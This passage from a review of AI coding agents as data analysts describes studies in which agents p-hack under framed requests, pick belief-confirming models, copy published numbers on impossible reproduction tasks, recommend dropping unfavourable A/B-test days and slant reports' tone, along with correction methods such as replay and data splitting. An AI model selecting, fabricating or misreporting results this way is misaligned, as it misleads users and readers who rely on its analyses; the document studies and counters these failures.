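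Honest uncertainty, the disagreement that remains when the question is precise and every analysis is sound, can be large. In the immigration data, Miao and colleagues kept 4,392 specifications that had passed an AI review. The middle 95% of the estimates spanned a range 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval of a single analysis. This ratio probably overstates honest uncertainty, because the specifications used different measures of immigration and of policy support, and many came from agents with opposing personas. Even so, a reader who saw only one confidence interval would greatly underestimate how much the answer depends on the analysis.

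### Agents and human teams

Agents seem to use many of the same methods as human researchers. In the immigration study, about 80% of the human specifications used methods that agents also used. Adding the 19 human scripts to ForkSCOPE's map did not change it much, although this is a small sample.

But agents can also miss entire approaches. All 150 agents in Gao and Xiao's trading study fitted a trend line by ordinary least squares, whereas 58% of teams in the human finance study they modelled it on worked with relative changes. The instructions asked for an average change per year, which may have encouraged the agents to fit a trend.

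Some researchers treat any such difference as a fault. O'Donovan (2026), in *AI "Errors"*, discusses a study by Huang, Menkveld and Yu that defines an AI error as a systematic departure from the distribution of human results. This definition is useful for finding differences, but human results are a poor standard of correctness. Menkveld (2026) reports that some human estimates fell below −100,000%, while the AI estimates had no such extreme tail. He acknowledges that this "error" could be called benevolent because it removes a bias.

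The choices and team characteristics that the researchers identified explained only 2.6% of the variance for the human teams in the immigration study. The larger shares in some agent studies don't show that agents are more predictable, because those studies used different questions and had more complete records of each analysis.

### Why the agents of 2024 looked more uniform

In BLADE, ten runs of a 2024 language model found few of the statistical models that experts considered defensible, while the 2026 studies describe wide disagreement. These findings are compatible because BLADE counts how many approved options a set of runs covers, whereas the newer studies measure how far apart the results are. If half of the agents count dollars, half count shares and none considers anything else, coverage is low but the estimates have opposite signs.

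The studies also used different groups of agents. BLADE ran one model repeatedly with the same instructions, whereas Bertran and colleagues combined four models with five personas, some of which required the agent to search for supporting evidence. Recent agents can still choose similar analyses, as the Codex agents did when nearly all counted shares. Newer agents also take more steps, which gives them more opportunities to diverge. To find out whether agents have become more diverse, researchers would have to run old and new models on the same questions with the same prompts and apply both measures to the results.

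## Analyses shaped by what the user wants to find

Bertran and colleagues told some of their agents to look for supporting evidence. Real users are seldom so blunt, but many hope for a particular answer, and their prompts can reveal it. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) separates the intelligence to choose suitable methods from the integrity to keep to them under pressure. A reliable analyst needs both. BLADE measures only the intelligence, because nobody in the test hopes for a particular result.

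### Where the wish can enter

Suppose an official from a referees' association gives an agent the soccer table and hopes to hear that there is no bias. That hope could affect which specifications the agent tries. For example, the agent might get an odds ratio of 1.31 and keep adding covariates until the ratio falls. The hope could also affect which result the agent reports, if the agent fits 20 reasonable models and presents the one with the odds ratio closest to 1. Or it could affect only the interpretation, so that the agent reports 1.31 with the correct interval but calls the difference too small to matter.

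Researchers can test how a user's wish affects an analysis by running the same task with and without the wish and keeping every model the agent fits. If the set of fitted models changes, the wish has changed the specifications. If the set stays the same but the agent reports a different model from it, the wish has changed the selection. If the estimates are the same but the conclusions differ, the wish has changed the verdict. A study that keeps only the final reports can't separate changes in specifications from changes in selection.

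### Open requests for a significant result

Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026) tested the most direct kind of pressure in *Do Claude Code and Codex P-hack?* They gave the two agents data from four published political science papers that had found little or no effect. Their eight prompts combined two descriptions of the research with four levels of pressure for a significant result. They ran each prompt ten times per agent on each paper, for a total of 640 sessions.

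According to Balani and Panda's summary in *Reporting Under Pressure* (2026), both agents kept their estimates stable under ordinary prompts and refused direct requests to produce significant results, which they said would be scientific misconduct. But when the request was framed differently, they searched systematically through specifications, and their estimates grew.

The estimates grew more when the research design left the analyst more freedom. In a randomised trial, the difference between the group averages is unbiased even without covariates, so most reasonable specifications give similar answers. In a regression discontinuity study, the analyst has to decide how close to the cutoff a case must be, and in an observational study, which confounders to adjust for. Either choice can change the estimate a lot, so a biased search can inflate it more.

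The agents seem to have reacted more to how the search was described than to the search itself, since they ran it once the description changed. Their refusals therefore protect better against a careless user than against a determined one. Some of the stability could also come from memory, because the papers were already published and Zhang and Li found that agents often keep a published answer even when the data no longer support it.

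Users who openly ask an agent for the result they want sometimes get it. Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues (2026), in *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale*, describe an agent that Meta employees use for A/B tests, in which a company randomly shows users one of two versions of a product and compares the results. In "a number of sessions", the agent recommended p-hacking techniques such as dropping the days with unfavourable readings. Some employees asked it to find any seven-day period with a significant result, or a valid reason to remove an inconvenient date, and these requests occasionally worked. Daley and colleagues don't name the underlying model or report how often these problems occurred.

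Dropping a few days can greatly increase the chance of a false positive. Suppose the new version has no effect, the test runs for 14 days, and the daily differences are independent. An ordinary test has a 2.5% chance of showing a significant gain. If the agent always removes the two worst days and runs the same test on the other 12, the chance is about 12%. Looking for a good week also makes false positives more likely. A four-week experiment contains 22 seven-day periods, and testing only the four that don't overlap gives a 19% chance of at least one significant result in either direction.

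In Meta's system, the language model chooses which procedures to run and fixed code computes every quantity in the result, so the model can't invent numbers. This is a sensible design, but it doesn't prevent p-hacking. The code would correctly compute a p-value for the remaining 12 days even though the agent had picked them after seeing the results.

Daley and colleagues also point out that analysts' time used to limit such searches, whereas an agent can check another metric or time window in seconds. Meta now audits completed sessions for searches across metrics or time windows, and for exclusions or experiment extensions made after someone has seen the results. An agent may look anywhere when debugging, but product launch decisions should rest on the metrics and duration that the team fixed beforehand.

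### Beliefs without a request

Miao and colleagues tested whether a belief can shape an analysis when nobody asks for a particular result. They used four questions on which researchers disagree: how immigration affects support for the welfare state, how coffee affects health, how social media affects teenagers' mental health, and how the balance between two groups of gut bacteria affects body mass index.

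The agents ran in Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6. Each got a short paragraph stating a belief that some researchers hold, followed by an instruction to analyse the data rigorously. No prompt mentioned p-hacking or asked for a particular finding. Twenty agents worked on each side of each question, which gave 160 reports. Each agent fitted 100 models over ten rounds and chose which results to report.

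Agents with opposing beliefs reached different conclusions on all four questions. For immigration, Miao and colleagues compared the agents with 42 human teams that had stated a view. The table gives the size of the average gap between the pro-immigration and anti-immigration sides. A z-statistic is an estimate divided by its standard error.

| | Gap in the estimates | Gap in the z-statistics |
|---|---|---|
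| Human teams | 0.028 | 0.6 |
| Agents | 0.020 | 5.7 |
| Agents, with the link to immigration broken | 0.008 | not given |

The agents' gap in the estimates was 72% of the human teams' gap, but their gap in the z-statistics was about nine times as large as the human teams'. The agents therefore disagreed somewhat less than the human teams about the size of the effect, but their reports made the evidence look much stronger. The apparent strength of the evidence is probably the more serious problem for someone who reads only one report.

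The last row comes from data in which immigration had no real connection with attitudes to welfare. The two sides still disagreed, so their analysis choices alone can create a gap. But the gap was two and a half times as large on the real data, which suggests that the agents also used genuine patterns there, such as differences between countries. Miao and colleagues found similar gaps with Codex running GPT-5.4. Fixing the estimand in advance didn't remove the gaps, so the two sides weren't just measuring different things.

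In the logs, agents with opposing beliefs got nearly identical results in the first round. Their results then diverged from round to round as they explored different specifications. At the end, they tended to select a model that fitted their belief better than the average model from their tenth round. Exploration and selection both contributed substantially to the final gap on all four questions.

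One pair of agents shows how exploration can go wrong without any obviously bad decision. Both fitted a simple regression and got slightly negative estimates. The anti-immigration agent took this as evidence that immigration reduces support for welfare. The pro-immigration agent suspected differences between countries had confounded the comparison and planned to adjust for country and survey year.

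That suspicion was reasonable, and the adjusted model may well be better. But the agent might not have looked for a confounder if the first estimate had been positive. This is the forking-paths problem again, except that a belief determines which results the agent examines more closely.

### Why the reports pass review

A reviewer who sees only the final analysis is unlikely to notice any of this. Miao and colleagues had Codex with GPT-5.4 check each of the 160 reported analyses for major methodological errors, and 137 (86%) passed. The pass rates for opposing beliefs did not differ significantly. The gaps described above are between analyses that passed.

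People with doctoral-level training in statistics or related fields then reviewed 40 of the analyses, without knowing that an AI had produced them. Three reviewers read each analysis, and 31 (78%) passed by majority vote. The reviewers saw a summary about as detailed as a typical publication, so they could judge the chosen model but not the 99 others.

Most of the reports probably contained no obvious major error, but it is much less clear that the AI reviewer could pick out the bad ones. It agreed with the human majority on 28 of the 40 analyses, or 70%. Two reviewers who independently passed 86% and 78% of analyses at random would also agree about 70% of the time. The human reviewers didn't agree much with each other either.

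Since readers can't detect the selection from the report alone, Miao and colleagues propose comparing the reported result with those of other plausible analyses. Their m-value, short for multiverse value, is the chance that a plausible analysis of the same data would lead to a claim at least as extreme as the reported one. Unlike a p-value, it keeps the data fixed and varies the analysis.

A procedure called Agentic Bootstrap estimates the m-value. Agents sample many plausible analysis paths and log every result, including those nobody would have chosen to report. The estimate is the share of logged results that are at least as extreme as the reported one. If 20 of 1,000 results meet that threshold, the m-value is 0.02.

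Miao and colleagues calculated m-values for the human analyses of the immigration data. Of these analyses, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05 and 1.8% had one below 0.01, compared with the 5% and 1% expected if the teams had drawn their analyses at random from the same distribution. This excess of extreme results is consistent with some teams favouring results that suited them.

But selection is only one possible explanation. About a fifth of the human specifications used methods that the agents had not, so the human teams were partly drawing from a different distribution. A low m-value is a good reason to ask how an analyst arrived at a result, but it doesn't mean that the analysis is wrong. If one analyst adjusts for an important confounder and everyone else misses it, the correct result will look extreme. A biased result can also have a high m-value if most of the sampled analyses share the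 same bias.

### Stable estimates with a different verdict

*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* used the same immigration question and appeared to reach the opposite conclusion. The study ran Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5, 20 times each. When given an anti-immigration belief, both agents changed their methods, but the overall estimates and verdicts did not change.

Differences between the two studies could explain this. Miao and colleagues compared opposite beliefs, while *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* compared one belief with none, so any gap in the latter would probably be smaller. More importantly, Miao and colleagues required each agent to choose one model out of 100. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Claude Code delivered an average of 53 estimates per run and Codex 18, and the researchers compared all of them, which doesn't capture the effect of selecting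 one result to report. Miao and colleagues also required ten rounds of revision, which the other study did not, and their gap was close to zero before revision began. Newer models may also be steadier, but these studies can't show that because so much else differs.

The researchers then told the agents to select results that supported the hypothesis that immigration reduces support for social policy. Claude Code's estimates stayed essentially the same, but it concluded that the hypothesis was supported in 90% of runs, up from 10%.

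A verdict depends on a rule for turning estimates into a conclusion. An agent might decide, for example, to call the hypothesis supported if at least four of six estimates are negative and significant. It could later loosen the rule to two of six, or omit the rule and argue from whichever estimates fit. Claude Code mostly omitted the rule. Under the neutral prompt, 77% of its confidence intervals included zero, but 19% of its estimates were negative and significant. In a run with 53 estimates, that is roughly ten it could cite as support.

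The researchers had asked for supporting results, which makes the size of the shift less surprising. Someone who gives that instruction shouldn't be misled by the answer, but a colleague who receives the report without the prompt could be. The reversal occurred in only one of the two agents. Human teams' conclusions can also differ from their estimates. Among the 73 human teams, the share of supportive test results explained only about a third of the variation in their written conclusions.

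### When the agent can see the expected answer

A prompt can also reveal what the user expects by including the published result. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 221 tasks from 54 papers. Three of the researchers also worked on the immigration study. An agent received a paper's data and code, with identifying details removed, and had to reproduce particular results. Ten tasks were impossible because data or code were missing, and the right answer was to say so.

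Without the paper, Claude Code with Opus 4.6 got 93.4% of the tasks right and Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex got 62.1%. Both recognised every impossible task in all three runs. Claude Code fully identified only 11% of the papers from their code and data, and Codex identified none, so the agents probably didn't remember most of the results.

Alizadeh and colleagues then also gave the agents a PDF of the paper. Overall accuracy rose slightly, to 94.5% for Claude Code and 65.4% for Codex. But on the ten impossible tasks, each run three times, accuracy fell from 100% to 63.3% for Claude Code (11 wrong answers out of 30) and to 90% for Codex (3 out of 30). The agents tended to take the expected number from the paper instead of reporting that they couldn't compute it.

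The researchers also tried a confirmatory prompt, which told the agents to prioritize matching the paper's results over faithfully running its code. Accuracy stayed stable or rose on the tasks that could be reproduced, but the prompt led agents to invent results where none could be computed.

This makes the gains in accuracy hard to interpret. Some of the help from the PDF was legitimate. The share of tasks on which Codex produced no answer dropped from 17.8% to 12.2%, probably because the PDF showed it the order in which to run the files. But an agent that copies the right number from the paper also gets full marks. Copying and computing lead to different scores only on the ten impossible tasks. A user who wants an independent check of a published result would be safer withholding the paper until the agent has reported its own numbers.

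### Changes in fact and changes in tone

Even when someone else has done the analysis, a model can misreport it. Balani and Panda gave a language model fixed summaries of statistical results, so it had no specifications to choose. They wrote one for each of four situations: a real effect, an apparent effect caused by a confounder, a clear null result from 120 observations, and an inconclusive result from only 24.

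Each summary came with one of four instructions. The neutral one asked for a balanced description, and another asked for complete honesty. A third asked the model to build the strongest positive case, and the fourth asked it to look only for weaknesses, though neither of these asked it to say anything false. Thirty runs of each combination gave 480 responses.

Another language model then compared each response with the correct interpretation. It recorded whether the factual conclusion was wrong and whether the tone was more positive or negative than a neutral statement would be. Each cell gives the share with a wrong conclusion, followed by the share with a slanted tone, in percent:

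| Data | Neutral | Honest | Positive case | Only weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real effect | 0 / 0 | 0 / 10 | 3 / 47 | 97 / 100 |
| Confounded | 0 / 7 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 13 | 0 / 83 |
| Clear null | 0 / 0 | 0 / 7 | 0 / 90 | 7 / 100 |
| Too little data | 3 / 3 | 13 / 7 | 100 / 97 | 70 / 100 |

When told to look only for weaknesses, the model nearly always cast doubt on a real effect that was consistent and highly significant, citing the sample size or suspiciously uniform results. Asking for criticism is often a good way to make a model less agreeable, but here it caused a different error. A user who trusts such a report might abandon a sound finding.

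When asked to make a positive case from too little data, the model usually declined to claim an effect and mentioned the small sample. But it then mistakenly called the result a clean or credible null, when the data couldn't distinguish between no effect and an effect that the study had missed. It may have overcorrected slightly for the request. Across all 480 responses, the judge found only five that made the results look better than they were.

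The model never got the confounded result wrong, whatever instruction it was given. The summary showed that the apparent effect failed a check, so a critical reader had a real flaw to point to and someone building a positive case had little supporting evidence.

These percentages may not hold for other datasets, because each situation had only one summary and the 30 runs repeated the same test. The judge also applied its marks inconsistently. Its instructions reserved the tone mark for responses that reached essentially the right conclusion, but it gave that mark to all 30 critical reports on the real effect and also marked 29 of them as factually wrong. The clearest finding is that tone can change a great deal while the conclusion stays correct, as in the positive reports on the clear null.

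### Why agents resist in one place and give way in another

Agents often refuse open requests to p-hack, and their estimates can be very steady. But the same kinds of agents favour results the user would welcome and draw the conclusions that a prompt suggests. One likely reason is that an open request for significance resembles textbook misconduct, which a language model can easily recognise. Choosing the more favourable of two defensible statistical models doesn't look like misconduct, and often isn't. It becomes a problem when an agent consistently chooses the more favourable one, which is hard to detect within a single analysis.

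The immigration study concludes that, in its setting, the bias is in interpretation, not estimation. The best evidence is that one prompt reversed Claude Code's verdicts without changing its estimates. But that prompt told the agent to select supporting results, so the agent could comply without changing how it estimated anything. The conclusion also applies to the full set of estimates, whereas most users see one headline number. Miao and colleagues show that a belief can shift that number considerably. A user who asks for the most compelling finding is also asking the agent to select results.

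Steady estimates are therefore reassuring only if the report includes every estimate the agent produced, or if the agent had no opportunity to choose. This also explains why Asher and colleagues found stable estimates in one condition and inflated ones in another. The agents had the same data and presumably the same statistical knowledge in both conditions, but only one framing led them to search among possible analyses.

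Agents that are better at analysis aren't necessarily harder to sway. In the reproduction tests, Claude Code solved far more tasks than Codex, but it gave more than three times as many unsupported answers to the impossible tasks once it could see the paper. In the immigration study, Claude Code ran about three times as many statistical models as Codex and was the agent whose verdicts reversed. The newest language models named in these experiments are Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, so it is unclear whether the current leading models are more resistant.

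## Checking and correcting a result that an agent selected

The forking-paths problem can make an agent's p-value misleading even if the user has no preferred answer and the agent isn't looking for one. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) gives the example of an agent studying how a higher minimum wage affects employment. The agent looks at teenagers and adults, sees a larger change among teenagers, and reports a test for that group alone.

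Suppose the minimum wage affects neither teenagers nor adults. A test planned in advance for either group would have a 5% false-positive rate. But the agent reports the group with the larger change, which usually has the smaller p-value. If the two results are independent, the smaller p-value is below 0.05 in 1 − 0.95² = 9.75% of datasets. The false-positive rate is therefore almost twice the nominal 5%, even though the agent ran a valid test and described it accurately.

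To correct the p-value, one has to know how strongly the agent's choice depended on the data.

### Significant findings in data without effects

Gunsilius and colleagues simulated 100 datasets from an imaginary employment programme. Each dataset has 2,000 participants, half of them randomly assigned to the programme, and nine outcomes, such as earnings and health, after 6 and 12 months. The programme has no effect on any outcome. In the prompt, the researchers encouraged the agent to explore the data and asked for a "compelling, defensible finding", but they also told it to explain its choice and discuss how exploratory the finding was.

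| Agent | Reports a significant effect |
|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% |

With 18 independent tests, the chance of at least one significant result would be only 60%, so Luna probably also varied the sample or the covariates. The researchers also ran programs that Luna had written for this kind of data on new datasets without effects. Of the results, 4.1–5.9% were significant, so the tests themselves were sound and nearly all the false positives came from selection.

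Newer agents seem better at resisting pressure from an assigned belief, but they can still select a result when someone asks for a compelling one. Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the immigration experiment by Miao and colleagues with the same prompts and a corrected version of the data. With Sonnet 4.6, the model used in the original experiment, 13 of 18 anti-immigration agents reported significant negative effects and 9 of 19 pro-immigration agents reported significant positive ones. With Sonnet 5.5 and Luna, no agent reported a significant result that matched its assigned belief.

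### Rerunning the agent on other data

The replay method of Gunsilius and colleagues relies on the fact that an agent, unlike a human researcher, can start afresh on altered data. It works as follows:

1. Save the agent's final code, its p-value, and its statement of the model and null hypothesis it used.
2. Draw random subsamples of the data and run the saved code on each. A subsample is favourable if its p-value is no larger than the one the agent reported.
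3. Start the agent afresh on a number of favourable subsamples and a number of others, with the original prompt.
4. Have each new run state its own model and null hypothesis, then judge whether they match the original ones.
5. Compare how often the agent reselects the original analysis in the two groups.

The subsamples have to look like ordinary datasets. Early in the project, agents noticed that the sample size in the documentation didn't match the data and spent time trying to reconcile them, so the researchers now update the documentation for each subsample. They also draw each row at most once, because an agent might notice and react to the repeated rows that the more common bootstrap method allows.

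### Deriving the correction

Let $u$ be the reported p-value, $p$ the p-value that the saved code gives on a random dataset without an effect, and $S$ the event that the agent selects this analysis. The corrected p-value is the chance of a result at least this favourable among the datasets on which the agent selects the analysis. By Bayes' rule, it is

$$P(p\le u\mid S)=\frac{P(p\le u)\,P(S\mid p\le u)}{P(S)}=u\,\lambda(u),\qquad \lambda(u)=\frac{P(S\mid p\le u)}{P(S)}.$$

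The second step uses $P(p\le u)=u$, which holds for a valid test. The selection multiplier $\lambda$ is how often the agent selects the analysis when it looks favourable, divided by how often the agent selects it overall.

Suppose the agent in the minimum-wage example reports p = 0.03 for teenagers. Out of 1,000 datasets without an effect, about 30 would give teenagers a p-value of 0.03 or less. The agent would report on teenagers in nearly all of those 30, but in only 500 of the 1,000 overall. The multiplier is therefore 100%/50% = 2, and the corrected p-value is 0.03 × 2 = 0.06. Counting directly gives the same answer, since about 30 of the 500 reports on teenagers would have a p-value that small, and 30/500 = 0.06.

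If the choice doesn't depend on the result, the multiplier is 1 and the p-value stays the same. If the agent selects the analysis less often when it looks favourable, the multiplier is below 1 and the p-value falls.

To estimate the multiplier, let $a_1$ be the share of favourable subsamples on which the agent reselects the analysis and $a_0$ the share of the others. When there is no effect, favourable datasets make up a share $u$ of the total, so the overall selection rate is $ua_1+(1-u)a_0$ and the corrected p-value is

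$$\frac{u\,a_1}{u\,a_1+(1-u)\,a_0}.$$

### Rates after correction

Gunsilius and colleagues first tested the correction on a simple program that chose among six outcomes by a known rule, then on Luna. They also gave Luna data from three published economics studies after shuffling the treatment or adding a fake one, so that the treatment being tested had no effect. A result counted as significant after correction only if the upper end of a 95% confidence bound for the corrected p-value was below 0.05.

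| Data without effects | Significant as reported | Significant after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Program with a known rule (400 datasets) | 22% (expected) | 4.2% |
| Luna, simulated trial (99 datasets) | 98.0% | 5.1% |
| Luna, three published studies (102 datasets) | 97.1% | 5.9% |

In the simulated trial, Luna reselected its analysis on 10.1% of favourable subsamples and 0.31% of the others. The median multiplier was 19, which would raise a p-value of 0.01 to 0.19.

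The corrected rates are close to the 5% target, but 5.1% represents only five datasets, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 11%. In 19 of the 99 cases, none of the new runs chose the original analysis. The method gives no estimate in these cases, and the researchers counted them as not significant. This rule is sensible, but it means some false positives disappeared only because the agent's choice was too hard to repeat.

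The correction also reduces statistical power. When the programme raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, the corrected test found an effect in 49.5% of datasets, compared with 78.8% for a test of employment planned in advance. With a rise of 9.6 points, the figures were 87.9% and 99.0%.

### Two published datasets

The first application used survey data from a famous 1994 study by David Card and Alan Krueger, who compared 410 fast-food restaurants in New Jersey and Pennsylvania before and after New Jersey raised its minimum wage. Prompted for the most statistically compelling finding it could justify, Luna reported that the higher wage had raised employment by about 3.0 workers per restaurant, close to Card and Krueger's estimate of 2.3.

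The second used the data on immigration and support for the welfare state. The prompt came from a fictional pro-immigration think tank that wanted to lead a policy brief with the most compelling finding. Luna tried six questions about welfare and chose the one with "the clearest negative estimate". In that regression, countries with more immigrants showed less support for helping the unemployed, which was probably the opposite of what the think tank would have liked. Luna had described the other five regressions in its log as a check on breadth, not a search for a result.

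| | Minimum wage | Immigration |
|---|---|---|
| Reported p-value | 0.0252 | 0.0123 |
| Reselected on favourable subsamples | 143 of 1,135 | 79 of 500 |
| Reselected on the others | 133 of 1,850 | 32 of 500 |
| Multiplier | 1.72 | 2.42 |
| Corrected p-value | 0.0433 | 0.0299 |

These numbers agree with the formula. For the minimum wage, the two reselection rates are 12.6% and 7.2%, so the overall rate is 0.0252 × 12.6% + 0.9748 × 7.2% = 7.3%. Dividing 12.6% by 7.3% gives 1.72.

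The minimum-wage result narrowly fails the stricter rule based on the confidence bound because its upper bound is 0.052, but the immigration result remains significant. A correction therefore doesn't always overturn a finding, even when the agent clearly selected it.

The selection can be traced to individual decisions. Across the reruns on the minimum-wage data, agents chose a given measure of employment, or a given way of handling restaurant chains, 2 to 12.6 times as often when it gave the lowest p-value. AI reviewers judged at least 98.5% of these analyses methodologically sound, so a review would have missed the selection here too.

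Sol behaved much like Luna on the minimum-wage data, with a multiplier of 1.98. Sonnet 5.5 had a multiplier of almost exactly 1. It wrote that it wouldn't lead with the smallest p-value from about 30 looks at the data. It mentioned the original study in 18.7% of its logs, but its multiplier was still about 1 when the researchers disguised the data. Sonnet reported significant effects in 74% of the simulated trials, so its restraint here doesn't carry over to other tasks.

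The agentic bootstrap showed no sign of selection in the immigration finding. The m-value was 0.23 because agents with different prompts had produced many similar estimates from the same data.

### Why agents' own corrections don't solve the problem

Agents sometimes correct for multiple testing without being told to. On the minimum-wage data, Sol counted 26 specifications and applied Holm's method, a refinement of the Bonferroni correction, which raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. The correction is valid only if the list of possible tests is complete and doesn't depend on the data, but Sol listed the tests it happened to have run. In its runs on subsamples, the count ranged from 6 to 194, and 25–36% of the reruns reported an analysis that was not among the original 26.

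A complete list would include every analysis the agent might have reported on some other dataset. The reruns produced 129 different analyses, and a Bonferroni correction for only 38 would raise the p-value from 0.027 to 1. Sol's list was therefore too short to guarantee a valid correction, yet correcting for it still made the finding non-significant. The replay method raised the p-value to just 0.053 because it accounts only for how much the choice of this analysis depended on the data.

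In the simulated trials, the agents also failed to use the corrections they had made. Sol, Sonnet and Opus corrected nearly all of their significant findings, for a median of more than 300 tests, while Luna corrected 58%. But no agent returned the corrected p-value as its headline result, and the written reports gave it in their opening for only 7–25% of significant findings. Correcting for 300 tests would probably have removed most of the false findings if the agents had acted on it, so the lack of a statistical guarantee is only part of the problem.

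The agents' corrections were also inconsistent. In 49 simulated datasets with a real effect, Sol reported the same analysis each time, but it corrected for 18 tests in 40 runs and for none in the other nine. Its own corrections kept 30 of the 49 true findings, compared with 39 for a correction based on how it had selected that analysis.

### What the replay method assumes and costs

Replaying the agent gives a valid p-value only under several conditions. The user must write the prompt without having seen the data and then leave it unchanged. If the user reads a first result and asks for a different subgroup, they have done some of the selecting, and rerunning the agent doesn't capture that. Agents must also report their analyses accurately and recognise when two analyses are the same. For this reason, Gunsilius and colleagues had Sol check Luna's matches on the minimum-wage data.

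The most demanding condition is that selection must be stable. The multiplier comes from subsamples, so the agent must be at least as sensitive to favourable results there as on the full data. If a rival analysis becomes attractive only with the full sample, the correction could be too small, and more reruns wouldn't help. The theory also requires the subsamples to be a small fraction of the data, so that they retain little of whatever led to the original choice. They contained a tenth of the data in the simulations but more than a third in both applications, so the corrected p-values in the applications deserve somewhat less confidence.

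The agent also has to choose the same analysis reasonably often. A prompt such as "find me something interesting" may lead to a different analysis almost every time, which leaves nothing to compare. The method assumes that the original test is valid and can't detect a confounder, so the immigration result could remain significant after the correction and still reflect other differences between countries.

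Each correction in the simulations with Luna took 240 or 640 reruns, and the two applications took 1,000 and 3,000. Each analysis cost $1.68 in the study by Miao and colleagues. At that price, 640 reruns would cost about $1,100 and 3,000 would cost about $5,000. Those amounts may be reasonable for the main result of a paper, but not for a routine question.

### Holding back part of the data

A simpler approach is to let the agent explore one random part of the data, save its final code, and run that code once on the rest. The held-out data could not have influenced the choice of analysis, so the p-value from them is valid however the agent searched. The user can also change the prompt freely during exploration. Gunsilius and colleagues object that splitting the data restricts the agent's flexibility, and it does leave less data for both exploration and testing.

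But splitting the data may lose no more power than the replay method does. The researchers chose the two employment effects in their simulations so that a planned test on all 2,000 participants would detect them 80% and 99% of the time. By a rough calculation, the same test on 1,000 participants would detect them about 51% and 86% of the time, close to what the replay correction achieved. Splitting would do slightly worse than these figures, because an agent that explores only half of the data would pick an unaffected outcome more often. Even so, it needs only one extra run of the saved code instead of hundreds of runs of the agent, so it is probably the better choice for most users with a reasonably large new dataset.

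Madras and colleagues used this approach with their search agents, and combining it with a correction for multiple tests greatly lowered the false discovery rate.

Held-out data protect against selection only once. If the result is disappointing and the agent revises its analysis, those data become part of the search. Splitting also does little for a famous dataset, because the language model's training data may already include results from the full dataset. A confounder would affect both parts equally, so splitting would not reveal it. With only 46 countries, setting half aside may leave too few for a useful test, so the replay method is more attractive in that case.

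### Preregistering experiments with agents

Preregistering a study means publicly committing to its hypotheses, methods and analysis plan before collecting data. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, argues for preregistering experiments in which language models are the subjects rather than the analysts, such as tests of whether they share human biases. The researcher, not an agent, selects the result in these experiments, but the problem is similar because trying another prompt or model takes seconds and costs pennies.

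Vaccaro demonstrated the problem using anchoring, the tendency of an initial number to pull a person's later estimate towards it. She combined nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and a plausible answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers, for a total of 2,430 specifications. People typically score between 0.3 and 0.6 on the index she used, where 0 means no anchoring. The models' scores ranged from below 0 to above 1. A researcher could pick three models that all show human-like anchoring and present their agreement as a robustness check.

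Her template asks for the exact model versions, the full text of every prompt, the settings, the rules for handling refusals, and the main outcome and test. Researchers who plan to compare several models or prompts have to list them all in advance and report every result. They must also disclose how many prompts and models they tried beforehand.

Disclosing earlier trials matters most, because otherwise a researcher could try fifteen prompts and register only the one that worked. The template can't stop researchers from lying about this, and cheap experiments make such a search easy to hide. Horton, Filippas and Manning doubted that preregistration has much benefit when an experiment costs a dollar and takes half a minute. Vaccaro replies that cost used to limit the search, so something else now has to. Vaccaro's argument is stronger, although it depends on researchers registering before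 they experiment.

The evidence for preregistration comes from research on people. Preregistered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results. This is consistent with preregistration reducing selection, but researchers may also choose to preregister different kinds of hypotheses. The anchoring demonstration shows that there are many opportunities for selection, but it does not show that the template would reduce it.

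Vaccaro notes that these experiments often have no held-out test set, because the experiment is itself the evaluation. But researchers can usually collect new responses, which would show whether an effect was a fluke of the first sample, though not whether it holds for other prompts or models.

When the agent is the analyst, a user can get the same protection by specifying the whole analysis in the prompt before anyone looks at the data. But this gives up the agent's ability to notice unexpected problems and adapt to them, which is often a reason for using an agent.

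### Rechecking published papers

None of these methods works well for a paper that is already written, but one can still examine how much its conclusion depends on its analysis decisions. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) did this for 324 papers, using agents running on Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5. The papers reuse 13 natural experiments, outside events that affect some firms but not others, such as a change in state law.

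The agents followed a multiverse procedure similar to the one Gao and Xiao used for management papers, with a median of 192 specifications per paper. One agent fixes the specifications and the significance test before any agent estimates an alternative, so the procedure in effect preregisters each multiverse and enforces the plan in software.

For papers that claimed an effect, an average of 68% of the specifications had the published sign, and 25% had both that sign and a p-value below 0.10. Most of the specifications that failed to meet both criteria therefore had the published sign but were not significant at the 10% level.

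The 25% probably understates how robust the papers are. The agents reproduced only 42% of the main estimates, often because they had to rebuild the data and ended up with a different sample. When they found the authors' data or code, they reproduced 15 of 18. The clearest evidence comes from 114 claims that the agents had reproduced and whose original specification they could identify:

| Decisions changed from the paper's own | Specifications that support the claim |
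|---|---|
| None | 81% |
| One | 64% |
| Two | 57% |
| Three or more | 47% |

The first figure is below 100% mainly because the agents often used a stricter significance test than the paper. The decline also shows a weakness of ordinary robustness tables, which usually change one decision at a time and so make a result look more robust than it is. In 16% of the papers that claimed an effect, a single decision could determine the outcome. In one paper, all specifications supported the claim under one accepted estimation method, but only 2% did under another.

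Gao and Xiao ran the procedure once per paper, with one agent judging which options were defensible. Their earlier test on management papers suggests that another model would sometimes reach a different verdict. The agents may also have remembered some of the papers.

Even a perfect multiverse analysis wouldn't show whether the authors had selected their result. Claims with larger published test statistics held up better, which is consistent with some barely significant results having come from selection. But a barely significant result is also more likely to lose significance when anything changes, even if the authors planned every step. Separating these explanations would require seeing how the same authors would have analyzed different data, which nobody can do.

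## When conclusions go further than the evidence

Even if an agent chooses a sound analysis and corrects for selection, it can still describe the result more strongly than the evidence allows. An overclaim is a statement in an agent's report that is stronger than its data or its record of work supports. There are four main kinds:

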